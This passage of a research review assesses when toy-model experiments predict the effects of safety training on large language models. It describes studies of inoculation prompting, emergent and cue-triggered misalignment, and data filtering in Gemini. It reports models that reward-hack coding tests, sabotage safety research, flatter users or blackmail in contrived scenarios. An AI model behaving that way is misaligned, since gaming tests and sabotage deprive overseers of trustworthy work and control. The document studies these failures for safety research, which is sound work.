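Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested that prediction with coding tricks, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews. In four of five cases, how strongly a prompt drew out the behaviour before training had a correlation of 0.57 to 0.90 with how well it kept the model from learning that behaviour, so the initial effect explained about a third to four fifths of the variation. The fifth case used a base model that had not been trained to follow instructions, and no prompt made it cheat, so no correlation could be calculated.

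The protection could be substantial. Wichers and colleagues trained Qwen-2-7B entirely on solutions that cheat by hard-coding the expected output. With two of the four inoculation prompts, it wrote correct programs more often after training than before. But the effects of wording were hard to foresee. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" in "Behave as if the above solution is correct" made the prompt much less effective at preventing flattery.

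Tan, Woodruff and colleagues also tried the method on emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025, when models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice. Training with the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced such answers, while the model still learned the narrow task. A similar-looking prompt that did not describe the bad behaviour had no such effect.

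The experiments above all used SFT. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used reinforcement learning in real production coding environments. Models that learned to cheat on the tests became broadly misaligned and, among other things, sabotaged safety research. A prompt presenting the cheating as acceptable largely prevented this broader misalignment, but the models still cheated. The goal was different in the Spanish experiment, where inoculation removed the habit itself.

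In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B with 103 coding problems whose tests were deliberately wrong. They averaged ten measures of misalignment into one score. Across five runs without inoculation, models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation, scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

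By contrast, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, and the prompt that asked the model to hack had the highest average misalignment. In reply to a reader, the team agreed that low rates and wide error bars make it hard to conclude much. Inoculation is also hard to test when misalignment appears only sometimes. According to *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the cheating was consistent across the institute's Olmo and GPT-OSS models, but the broader misalignment was inconsistent between models and runs.

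*Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a cleaner result on a small arithmetic task. Two Qwen models cheated nearly 100% of the time with the inoculation prompt and almost never without it. Because this compares the same trained models with and without the prompt, it shows that the cheating depends on the prompt, but not how much the models would have cheated if they had been trained without inoculation.

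### Beliefs that do not inoculate

An inoculation prompt works only while the developer controls the training prompts, so Jose and Stastny tried to plant the same message as a belief. They trained Llama on about 56,000 synthetic documents describing reward hacking as a useful way to find and fix flaws, then ran the same reinforcement learning without the prompt.

Every behavioural test indicated that the model had adopted the belief. It defended the belief in debate and approved of its own cheating. Yet after learning to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never read the documents. Its scores over four runs ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, which did not overlap with the range for those models.

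A second set of documents linked reward hacking to consequentialist ethics, a connection the model did not already make. This time the documents worked as intended, and models that learned to cheat also gave more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Jose and Stastny conclude that such training can create a new association more easily than override an old one. However, they tested only one model in one environment and do not claim to have isolated the reason.

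This matters for every experiment that uses an invented trait. Nothing in a model's pretraining links boxed answers to gift advice, but a lot of text links cheating to bad character. A method that steers an invented trait may therefore fail on a trait like cheating, and asking the model what it believes may not reveal the difference.

### Misalignment that waits for a cue

Inoculation can also look more successful than it is. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested models on the usual questions and then on versions that resembled the training data. One model was trained on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. None of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% were when the user was on a fishing trip.

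They found the same with insecure code diluted in ordinary, helpful conversations. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions, but to 22.3% when the prompt also asked for the answer as a Python string. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the questions with that added request. Later training on 10,000 harmless conversations did not fully remove the effect either.

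With inoculated models, the cue was the inoculation prompt or anything in a similar form, sometimes even a prompt with the opposite meaning. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues had seen signs of this when they found that a short system prompt about how the model writes code could bring the misalignment back. The problem was smaller when models trained on their own answers or on answers with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning usually involves both, so these SFT experiments may overstate the danger for models trained that way. Still, a trait that disappears when the prompt is removed, as speaking Spanish did, may have become conditional on a cue rather than weaker.

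### How stable is emergent misalignment?

Many of these experiments use emergent misalignment as their test case, so it matters how robust the effect is. Several teams have reproduced it in different model families, but its strength depends heavily on details that seem unrelated to ethics.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (July 2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice. In their first experiments, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. About 40 safe examples removed most of the misalignment, and further risky advice did not bring it back, which suggested that the misalignment was shallow. Once the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the recovered model again.

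The results also depended on the measure. Rao and colleagues found misalignment on eight innocent questions but no strong sign of it on a standard benchmark of harmful requests. They also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which earlier work had linked to the onset of misalignment. The turn appeared in the first phase of training but not in later ones, so it cannot serve as a general marker. These results come from one base model and mostly from one dataset.

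Li, Dai and colleagues argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (August 2026) that the spread of misalignment is predictable. Before the harmful training, they measured how far the model's activations for each of 822 test prompts lay from the average for the training prompts. After training, the models gave more harmful answers to prompts closer to that average. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before the harmful training.

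That figure probably overstates how well the method works. It comes from the best-performing layer, and the harmfulness scores are averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts, which hides the noise in single answers. The automatic judge's scores also correlated only 0.60 with a human's. Still, the pattern held across many layers, and it would explain why asking for a Python string brings out misalignment learned from code.

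The same team rewrote medical advice as code, and insecure code as advice, without changing the content. Changing the format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average. The format also affected the internal mechanism. Models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had similar "misalignment directions" in their activations, with a cosine of 0.77. The cosine between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Erasing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned.

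Emergent misalignment is therefore a reasonable test of which way an effect goes, such as whether a remedy helps at all. A misalignment rate measured on one dataset with one set of questions is a poor estimate of the rate elsewhere, and an internal direction found in one model may be useless in another.

### Methods that survived a larger model

Most planted behaviours stay in the model where researchers planted them. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, deliberately moved their methods to larger models. They had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent training methods against ten failures, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks, in open models of roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each method had about 30 minutes on one processor. For each benchmark, the agents' score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

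closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap to 1. The agents had to maximise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if the model fails to improve on any benchmark. A method also had to leave general abilities intact.

For all ten failures, the top method improved a benchmark that the agents had never seen. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, because optimising a single one did not produce a result that generalised.

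This is good evidence that the direction of an improvement can hold across a moderate change of scale. But the larger models had at most about 33 billion parameters, and Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* notes that nobody tested whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

An earlier project tested a longer jump, from small models to production models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. With Qwen models of 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, they recovered 97% of the performance gap between the two, while human researchers recovered 23%. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the effect vanished when Anthropic tried the winning method on its production models.

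### Why filters did so little in Gemini

In a planted-behaviour experiment, the researcher knows which examples carry the behaviour. For example, deleting the Spanish answers from a mixture of Spanish and French would leave the model no examples from which to learn Spanish. A developer might hope to remove an unwanted trait from a commercial model the same way.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that versions of Gemini with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the production models on most safety tests. This made Gemini look like a good candidate for filtering SFT data. If SFT causes a trait, removing the SFT examples that display it should reduce the trait.

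In Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026), Engels and Nanda examined why simple filtering of fine-tuning data often fails. They studied the tendencies to doubt that the year is really 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived scenario. They fine-tuned the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from the open Olmo project. Both traits appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but neither appeared when the answers to the same prompts came from Olmo's own training data.

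The researchers then identified the 734 prompts where one of the answers mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for the rest was enough to produce the date confusion, and swapping the two sources removed it. But when they dropped the 734 prompts and kept Gemini's other answers, almost nothing changed. The same happened with blackmail and 540 prompts that involved role-play.

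Gemini's remaining answers brought the trait back even without the examples that displayed it, perhaps because they contain milder versions of it or because they imply a character that would behave this way. Replacing the answers that displayed the trait worked because it showed the model something else to do in those situations.

Blackmail was especially hard to contain. Gemini's answers to 89 prompts about harmful requests, fewer than 1% of the total, raised the blackmail rate even when all the other answers came from Olmo's data. But the comparison with Olmo is harder to interpret for this trait, because the finished Olmo model almost never identified an opportunity for blackmail.

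## When should toy evidence count?

Researchers who cannot afford to train many copies of a frontier model use cheaper designs, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false. König and colleagues compare these designs by the kind of validity each puts at risk. Besides external and construct validity, they consider statistical validity, which requires enough data to rule out chance, and internal validity, which requires that the treatment caused the difference.

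| Design | Example | Main threat |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, same recipe | Using small Pythia models to predict what the largest one memorizes | External validity |
| Substitute treatment or outcome | Fine-tuning on private data to learn about pretraining on it | Construct validity |
| Comparison of released models | Asking whether newer architectures are better | Internal validity, because newer models also have different training data |
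| Many treatments in one run | Inserting biographies at random into web text | Internal validity, because all the inserted items change the same network |

Small models give researchers more statistical and internal validity but less external validity. By training a thousand networks of 10 million parameters, researchers can measure very precisely how networks of that size behave, but they will not see any behaviour that emerges only in larger networks. König and colleagues also warn that threats to validity accumulate when researchers combine designs, such as by training a small transformer on a grammar.

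According to the evidence König and colleagues collect, predictions of pretraining loss have carried over well from small models to large ones, but other predictions have done worse. Scaling laws for model and dataset size seem to hold only while the mix of pretraining data stays the same, and conclusions about which data to use can flip when another training setting changes. That is discouraging for safety training, which always changes the data. Still, König and colleagues expect a field to learn over time which threats matter for which questions, so a toy result can deserve some weight before anyone has run the large test.

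### Failures that come from tuning and noise

A toy may also fail to predict a large model because the researchers ran the toy badly. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) blame much of small models' poor reputation on hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that researchers choose before training. They fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on models of up to 268 million. When they used 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, no law was visible. With 16, they still could not estimate one reliably. With 64, a law appeared but predicted the larger models poorly, and it became accurate only with 256.

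Small models need the extra search because good configurations are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of configurations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random configurations therefore has about a 28% chance of finding a good one for the small model and a 73% chance for the larger. If a researcher compares two equally good designs at 4 million parameters, with four tries for each, there is about a 40% chance that only one design will get a good configuration and will wrongly appear better.

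A proper search is feasible at this size, since one run at a billion parameters takes as much compute as about 65,000 runs at 4 million. Lourie and colleagues used small runs to revisit whether a transformer's normalization layers should come before or after its main computations, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. Their runs favoured placing them before, which is today's standard practice. But the extrapolation to larger models was fragile. The curves implied that placing the layers after would eventually work better, at sizes beyond any tested, when the researchers let the two designs have different lowest possible losses, but not when they assumed the same lowest loss for both.

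Lourie and colleagues' work implies that a toy model's failure is weak evidence until someone has checked the tuning. They limit their method to pretraining loss with the training data held fixed, so it does not show that well-tuned toy models predict the effects of safety training.

The measurement on the real model can also be wrong. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets. They repeated each run with five random seeds and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, after four passes over the same data with the same settings, one copy of the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests and another fulfilled 82%. A toy prediction of 78% would look too high or too low depending on which copy the researchers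 trained. With that spread, even the average of five runs is uncertain by about two percentage points.

The direction was much more stable, with harmfulness rising substantially in every combination of model and dataset. Fraser and colleagues also fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the same questions, and its harmfulness rose far less, so the content of the new answers mattered more than the act of fine-tuning.

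Some measurements are better suited than others to comparisons across model sizes. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) ranked models trained on 25 datasets and measured how often the ranking at small sizes, from 60 to 750 million parameters, matched the ranking at 1 billion. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by how much one model's score fluctuated near the end of training. This ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks in how well rankings carried over, while neither the spread nor the fluctuation predicted this well alone. The benchmarks covered knowledge, mathematics and code, so the figure may differ for safety scores. Most safety researchers could still calculate the ratio easily, and a test with a low ratio is a poor choice for judging a toy model.

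### What other fields ask of a model

Psychiatric researchers have drawn conclusions about people from rats and monkeys for decades. In *The validity of animal models of depression* (1984), Paul Willner reviewed 18 animal models against three standards. A model has face validity if the animal's symptoms resemble the patient's. It has construct validity if the animal's behaviour and the human symptom have a common origin and the symptom has an established place in the disorder. It has predictive validity if the treatments that help patients also work in the animal. Willner could assess five of the models only for predictive validity, and seven only for predictive and face validity. The other six might meet all three standards.

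*Evaluating the validity of animal models of mental disorder* (van den Berg, 2022) describes Willner's demanding standard for predictive validity. Under this standard, a model should respond to effective drugs of different types and not to ineffective ones, and a drug's potency in the animal should match its potency in the clinic. In one well-known model, dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later failed to escape shocks they could have avoided. Several antidepressants reversed this helplessness, and drugs known to be ineffective did not. Willner could not apply the potency test because the drugs were too similar in strength.

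Toy studies of safety training rarely check whether a method that has already failed on real models also fails in the toy. This check matters because a toy in which every method works can't help a developer choose between them.

Van den Berg also reports that some researchers in the mid-twentieth century wanted an animal that reproduced a whole syndrome, while by the 2000s many preferred to model one component at a time. Belzung and Lemoine, in *Criteria of validity for animal models of psychiatric disorders*, later split Willner's standards into five, with a separate one for mechanism. Both changes suit toy models. A Markov chain might represent how one form of safety training changes the chance of leaving a harmful answer, though it can hardly represent safety training as a whole.

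Philosophers disagree about whether a model has to resemble its target at all. Batterman and Rice (2014), in *Minimal Model Explanations*, argue that a caricature can explain how real systems behave if we can show why the missing details make no difference. According to *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, their main example is a simulation of particles hopping on a hexagonal grid. It reproduces the flow of a real fluid through a pipe, although no real fluid is made of particles on a grid. A mathematical procedure shows why this works by removing small-scale details step by step until only the few properties that matter are left, such as the conservation of momentum.

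The philosopher Marc Lange objects that these properties are just features the caricature and the fluid share, so the caricature still explains the fluid by resembling it. Either way, physicists can show mathematically which details don't affect the flow. Nobody has comparable mathematics for safety training, so nobody can prove that it makes no difference whether a model learned from grammar strings or English. Researchers can only change such details and see what happens.

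### Six criteria

These precedents, together with the record of toy models so far, suggest six criteria for judging a toy result:

1. The toy and the real model receive the same intervention, and researchers measure the same outcome.
2. Researchers measure the proposed cause in both.
3. The result survives changes to the toy's arbitrary choices.
4. The result follows a trend across several model sizes.
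5. The experiment includes a control that would fail if the explanation were wrong.
6. Researchers state the prediction before the large test.

The first criterion protects construct validity. The toy in the Markov-chain study of toxic data, for example, did not include detoxification. But applying the criterion strictly would rule out some good toys. Labelling handwritten digits is very different from answering science questions, yet a toy that used it correctly predicted which training method would cause less forgetting. A mismatch is therefore a reason to hold the toy to a higher standard on the other criteria, and it matters most when the toy is used to predict the size of an effect.

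Measuring an intermediate cause can separate explanations that predict the same outcome. For example, safety training might make a model less likely to enter unsafe text or more likely to leave it, and researchers can estimate both probabilities in an existing model. This often takes less compute than other ways of learning about a large model, because it may not require any training. However, a supposed cause can be present without affecting the model's behavior. Safe and unsafe requests may form separate groups in a network's activations whether or not the model uses that separation to refuse. Researchers therefore get better evidence by erasing or changing the supposed cause and measuring the effect than by only finding it.

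Experimenters make many choices that their theory doesn't specify, such as the size of the vocabulary or the use of a single token for refusal. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examines one such choice, the training method, by comparing models that showed the same planted behaviour about equally often but had learned it in different ways. The logit lens, a tool that translates a model's internal activations into words, tended to reveal the planted behaviour more successfully in models that scored higher on the MMLU knowledge test (a correlation of 0.76 across 19 such models). A researcher who happened to use a training method that damages general ability could have concluded that the tool doesn't work.

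No one can vary everything, however, and a changed toy may fail only because it needs new hyperparameters. Matteucci and Neumann (2026), in *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies*, offer a way to decide how much variation is enough. They treat a study as valid if two repetitions, each with the same number of freshly drawn conditions, would probably give similar results, and they estimate the number needed from a small pilot. A handful of variants is too few. If an effect appears in all of 10 randomly chosen variants, it could still be absent from about a quarter of all possible variants, at the 95% confidence level. Because all the variants are toys, this criterion cannot replace a test on a larger model.

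A ladder of sizes comes closer to that test. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and measured how much computing power it took to bring each of several faults below a fixed level. The model for each fault is a power law

B = a·N^α

where N is the size of the model and B is the effort. If α is below 1, the effort grows more slowly than the model. Canale estimated an α of −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky stated preferences, so correcting these faults seems to become relatively easier with size. Within each ladder, though, the curve steepened towards 1 among the largest models.

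Canale proves that steepening is what we should expect if a fault is really a mixture of several, each with its own power law. Suppose the effort is

B = 100·N^0.5 + N^1.2

with N measured in multiples of the smallest model. The first term dominates at the bottom of the ladder, where the slope is 0.51. At 1,000 times the size it is 0.89, and at 100,000 times it is 1.18. A researcher who tested only small models would predict that the problem becomes relatively easier for ever, when in fact it eventually grows faster than the models do.

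A ladder of model sizes can also stop too low to be informative. *aiXamine* (2026), a comparison of released models, reports that safety plateaus at around 4 billion parameters in the families it examined, and suggests that smaller models may lack the capacity to generalize safety principles fully. If so, a ladder of toy transformers would include no model large enough to do so. The comparison also found that the method of alignment training affected safety more than size did. A ladder is most useful when every size gets the same training and the largest model is a real language model.

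A control tests whether the proposed explanation accounts for the result. De la Fuente and Conmy, for example, used replay answers from Sonnet to test whether any ordinary text would preserve the model's abilities, and Sonnet's did not. A control can rule out only explanations that someone has thought of, and the researchers still can't explain why a neutral sentence made their model box its answers.

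The sixth criterion is meant to stop researchers who already know what large models do from changing a toy's grammar, learning rate or definition of success until its results match. De la Fuente and Conmy predicted the failure of Sonnet's text before they tested it. Canale went further and registered an analysis plan in advance. Under the rule in that plan, two of the four faults, sycophancy and a planted backdoor, had no clear trend. A researcher free to choose the rule afterwards might have picked one that obscured this result.

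The order of the experiments matters because it is an indirect sign of how much freedom the researchers had to adjust the toy, which is harder to observe. It doesn't change the logical relation between the toy and the large model. An explanation with nothing to adjust therefore loses little by coming after the large-model result. Even an early prediction is worth little if it is so vague, or so likely anyway, that hardly any result could contradict it.

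The most important criteria depend on the claim. For a claim about the direction of an effect, the toy result must above all hold when arbitrary details of the toy model change. An advance prediction also adds a lot of support if experts disagreed about the direction. A claim about mechanism depends on measuring the proposed cause in both models and on the control. A claim about the size of an effect requires the same intervention and outcome in both models, a series of models from the toy up to real language models, and enough repeated runs of the real model to establish the true size.

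### How far a toy result should shift belief

Let H be the hypothesis that an effect has the predicted direction in a large model, and E the event that the toy shows it. Bayes' theorem gives

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

The left side is the odds of H after the toy experiment, and the first factor on the right is the odds before it. The second factor, the likelihood ratio, measures how much more often the toy shows the effect when large models have it than when they don't. The table uses invented probabilities for four kinds of toy.

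| Toy | Chance it shows the effect if H is true | Chance if H is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief in H, starting from 50% | Starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The set-up guarantees the result | 100% | 100% | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| Few checks | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% | 13% |
| Survives arbitrary changes | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 31% |
| Meets nearly all the criteria | 80% | 5% | 16 | 94% | 64% |

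The chance in the second column stays at 80% in the last three rows. The checks strengthen the evidence by making the toy model less likely to show an effect that large models lack. We learn nothing about large models from a toy model that was bound to produce its result, however dramatic. A surprising claim, such as the advice to add toxic text to pretraining data, can remain improbable even when a fairly good toy model supports it.

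The same arithmetic applies when a toy does not show the effect. In the third row, that result lowers belief in H from 50% to 20%. If poor tuning hides the effect, so that the toy shows it only 30% of the time when H is true, the same result lowers belief only to 47%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science* describes a disagreement over whether analogies can support a hypothesis. Mary Hesse thought they could if the two systems share real properties. Paul Bartha argues that scientists already know about the similarities, so noticing them cannot make any hypothesis more probable. He thinks an analogy can only show that a hypothesis is plausible enough to take seriously. Bartha seems right about mere resemblance, but researchers do not know the outcome of a toy experiment before they run it. That outcome is evidence about large models to the extent that toy and large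 models tend to agree, which has to be judged from their track record.

When toy models share an assumption, it is easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent toy models, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would together raise belief in a claim from 50% to 94%. But if both represent every refusal by the same single token, they may agree only because of that token, in which case the second adds little evidence.

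Selective reporting weakens the evidence more. Suppose a research group tries five independent designs like the one in the third row of the table and publishes a paper if any of them shows the effect. At least one design will show it 99.97% of the time if H is true and 67% of the time if H is false. The likelihood ratio falls from 4 to 1.5, so belief in H should rise from 50% to only 60%, but readers who see only the successful design will raise theirs to 80%.

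A similar filter affects the large tests. Imagine that researchers test 100 toy predictions on large models and half of them hold. If they publish 90% of the successes and 30% of the failures, the literature will contain 45 successes and 15 failures, an apparent success rate of 75%. In general,

published odds = true odds × (share of successes published / share of failures published)

so a reader who knew that successes were three times as likely to appear in print could divide the published odds of 3 to 1 by three and recover the true rate. Nobody knows this number for toy models. König and colleagues describe a documented case of the same problem in benchmark scores, where some companies test many versions of a model privately and publish the best result. The bias doesn't always favour success, since a paper that overturns a famous toy result, as happened with model collapse, is also easy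 to publish. Quiet failures of obscure toys are the ones most likely to be missing.

### The criteria applied to eight cases

The next table applies the six criteria to eight toy results. "No" means that a check failed or that nobody has reported it. "Unclear" in the last column means that the toy result and the large-model test appeared in the same paper, with no record of which prediction came first.

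| Toy result | Same intervention and outcome | Cause measured in both | Survives arbitrary changes | Trend over sizes | Control that could fail | Stated in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning hides the skill of counting letters | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Refusal in a grammar-trained transformer lies along one direction | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unclear |
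| Capacity for random strings predicts how well attackers can detect training data | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| More data from a rare Markov chain makes its features easier to separate | Partly | No | No | No | No | Unclear |
| Preference training on similar answers shifts probability to their opposite | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| More varied tasks favour reward-seeking | No | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
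| Models trained on their own output collapse | No | Partly | No | No | Partly | Unclear |
| Training on another model's text damages abilities | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |

Some of these ratings are debatable. The letter-counting result gets a "yes" for surviving changes because it appeared in three kinds of model, although the claim is limited to low learning rates. The damage from another model's text gets only a "partly" because it was clear on one test of ability but not on another.

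The criteria matter for different claims, so adding up the entries in a row would be a mistake. The account of preference training does best on the two criteria that matter for claims about mechanism. The law about detecting training data does best on those that matter for claims about size, and it is the only one tested at a series of model sizes. The claim about reward-seeking does well only on advance prediction, so it is a good candidate for a large-scale test but a poor basis for deciding how many tasks to train on.

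Several of the gaps would take few resources to fill. The refusal model is tiny, so a university group could replace its single refusal token with a varied set of refusals, retrain the model many times, and check whether one direction still dominates.
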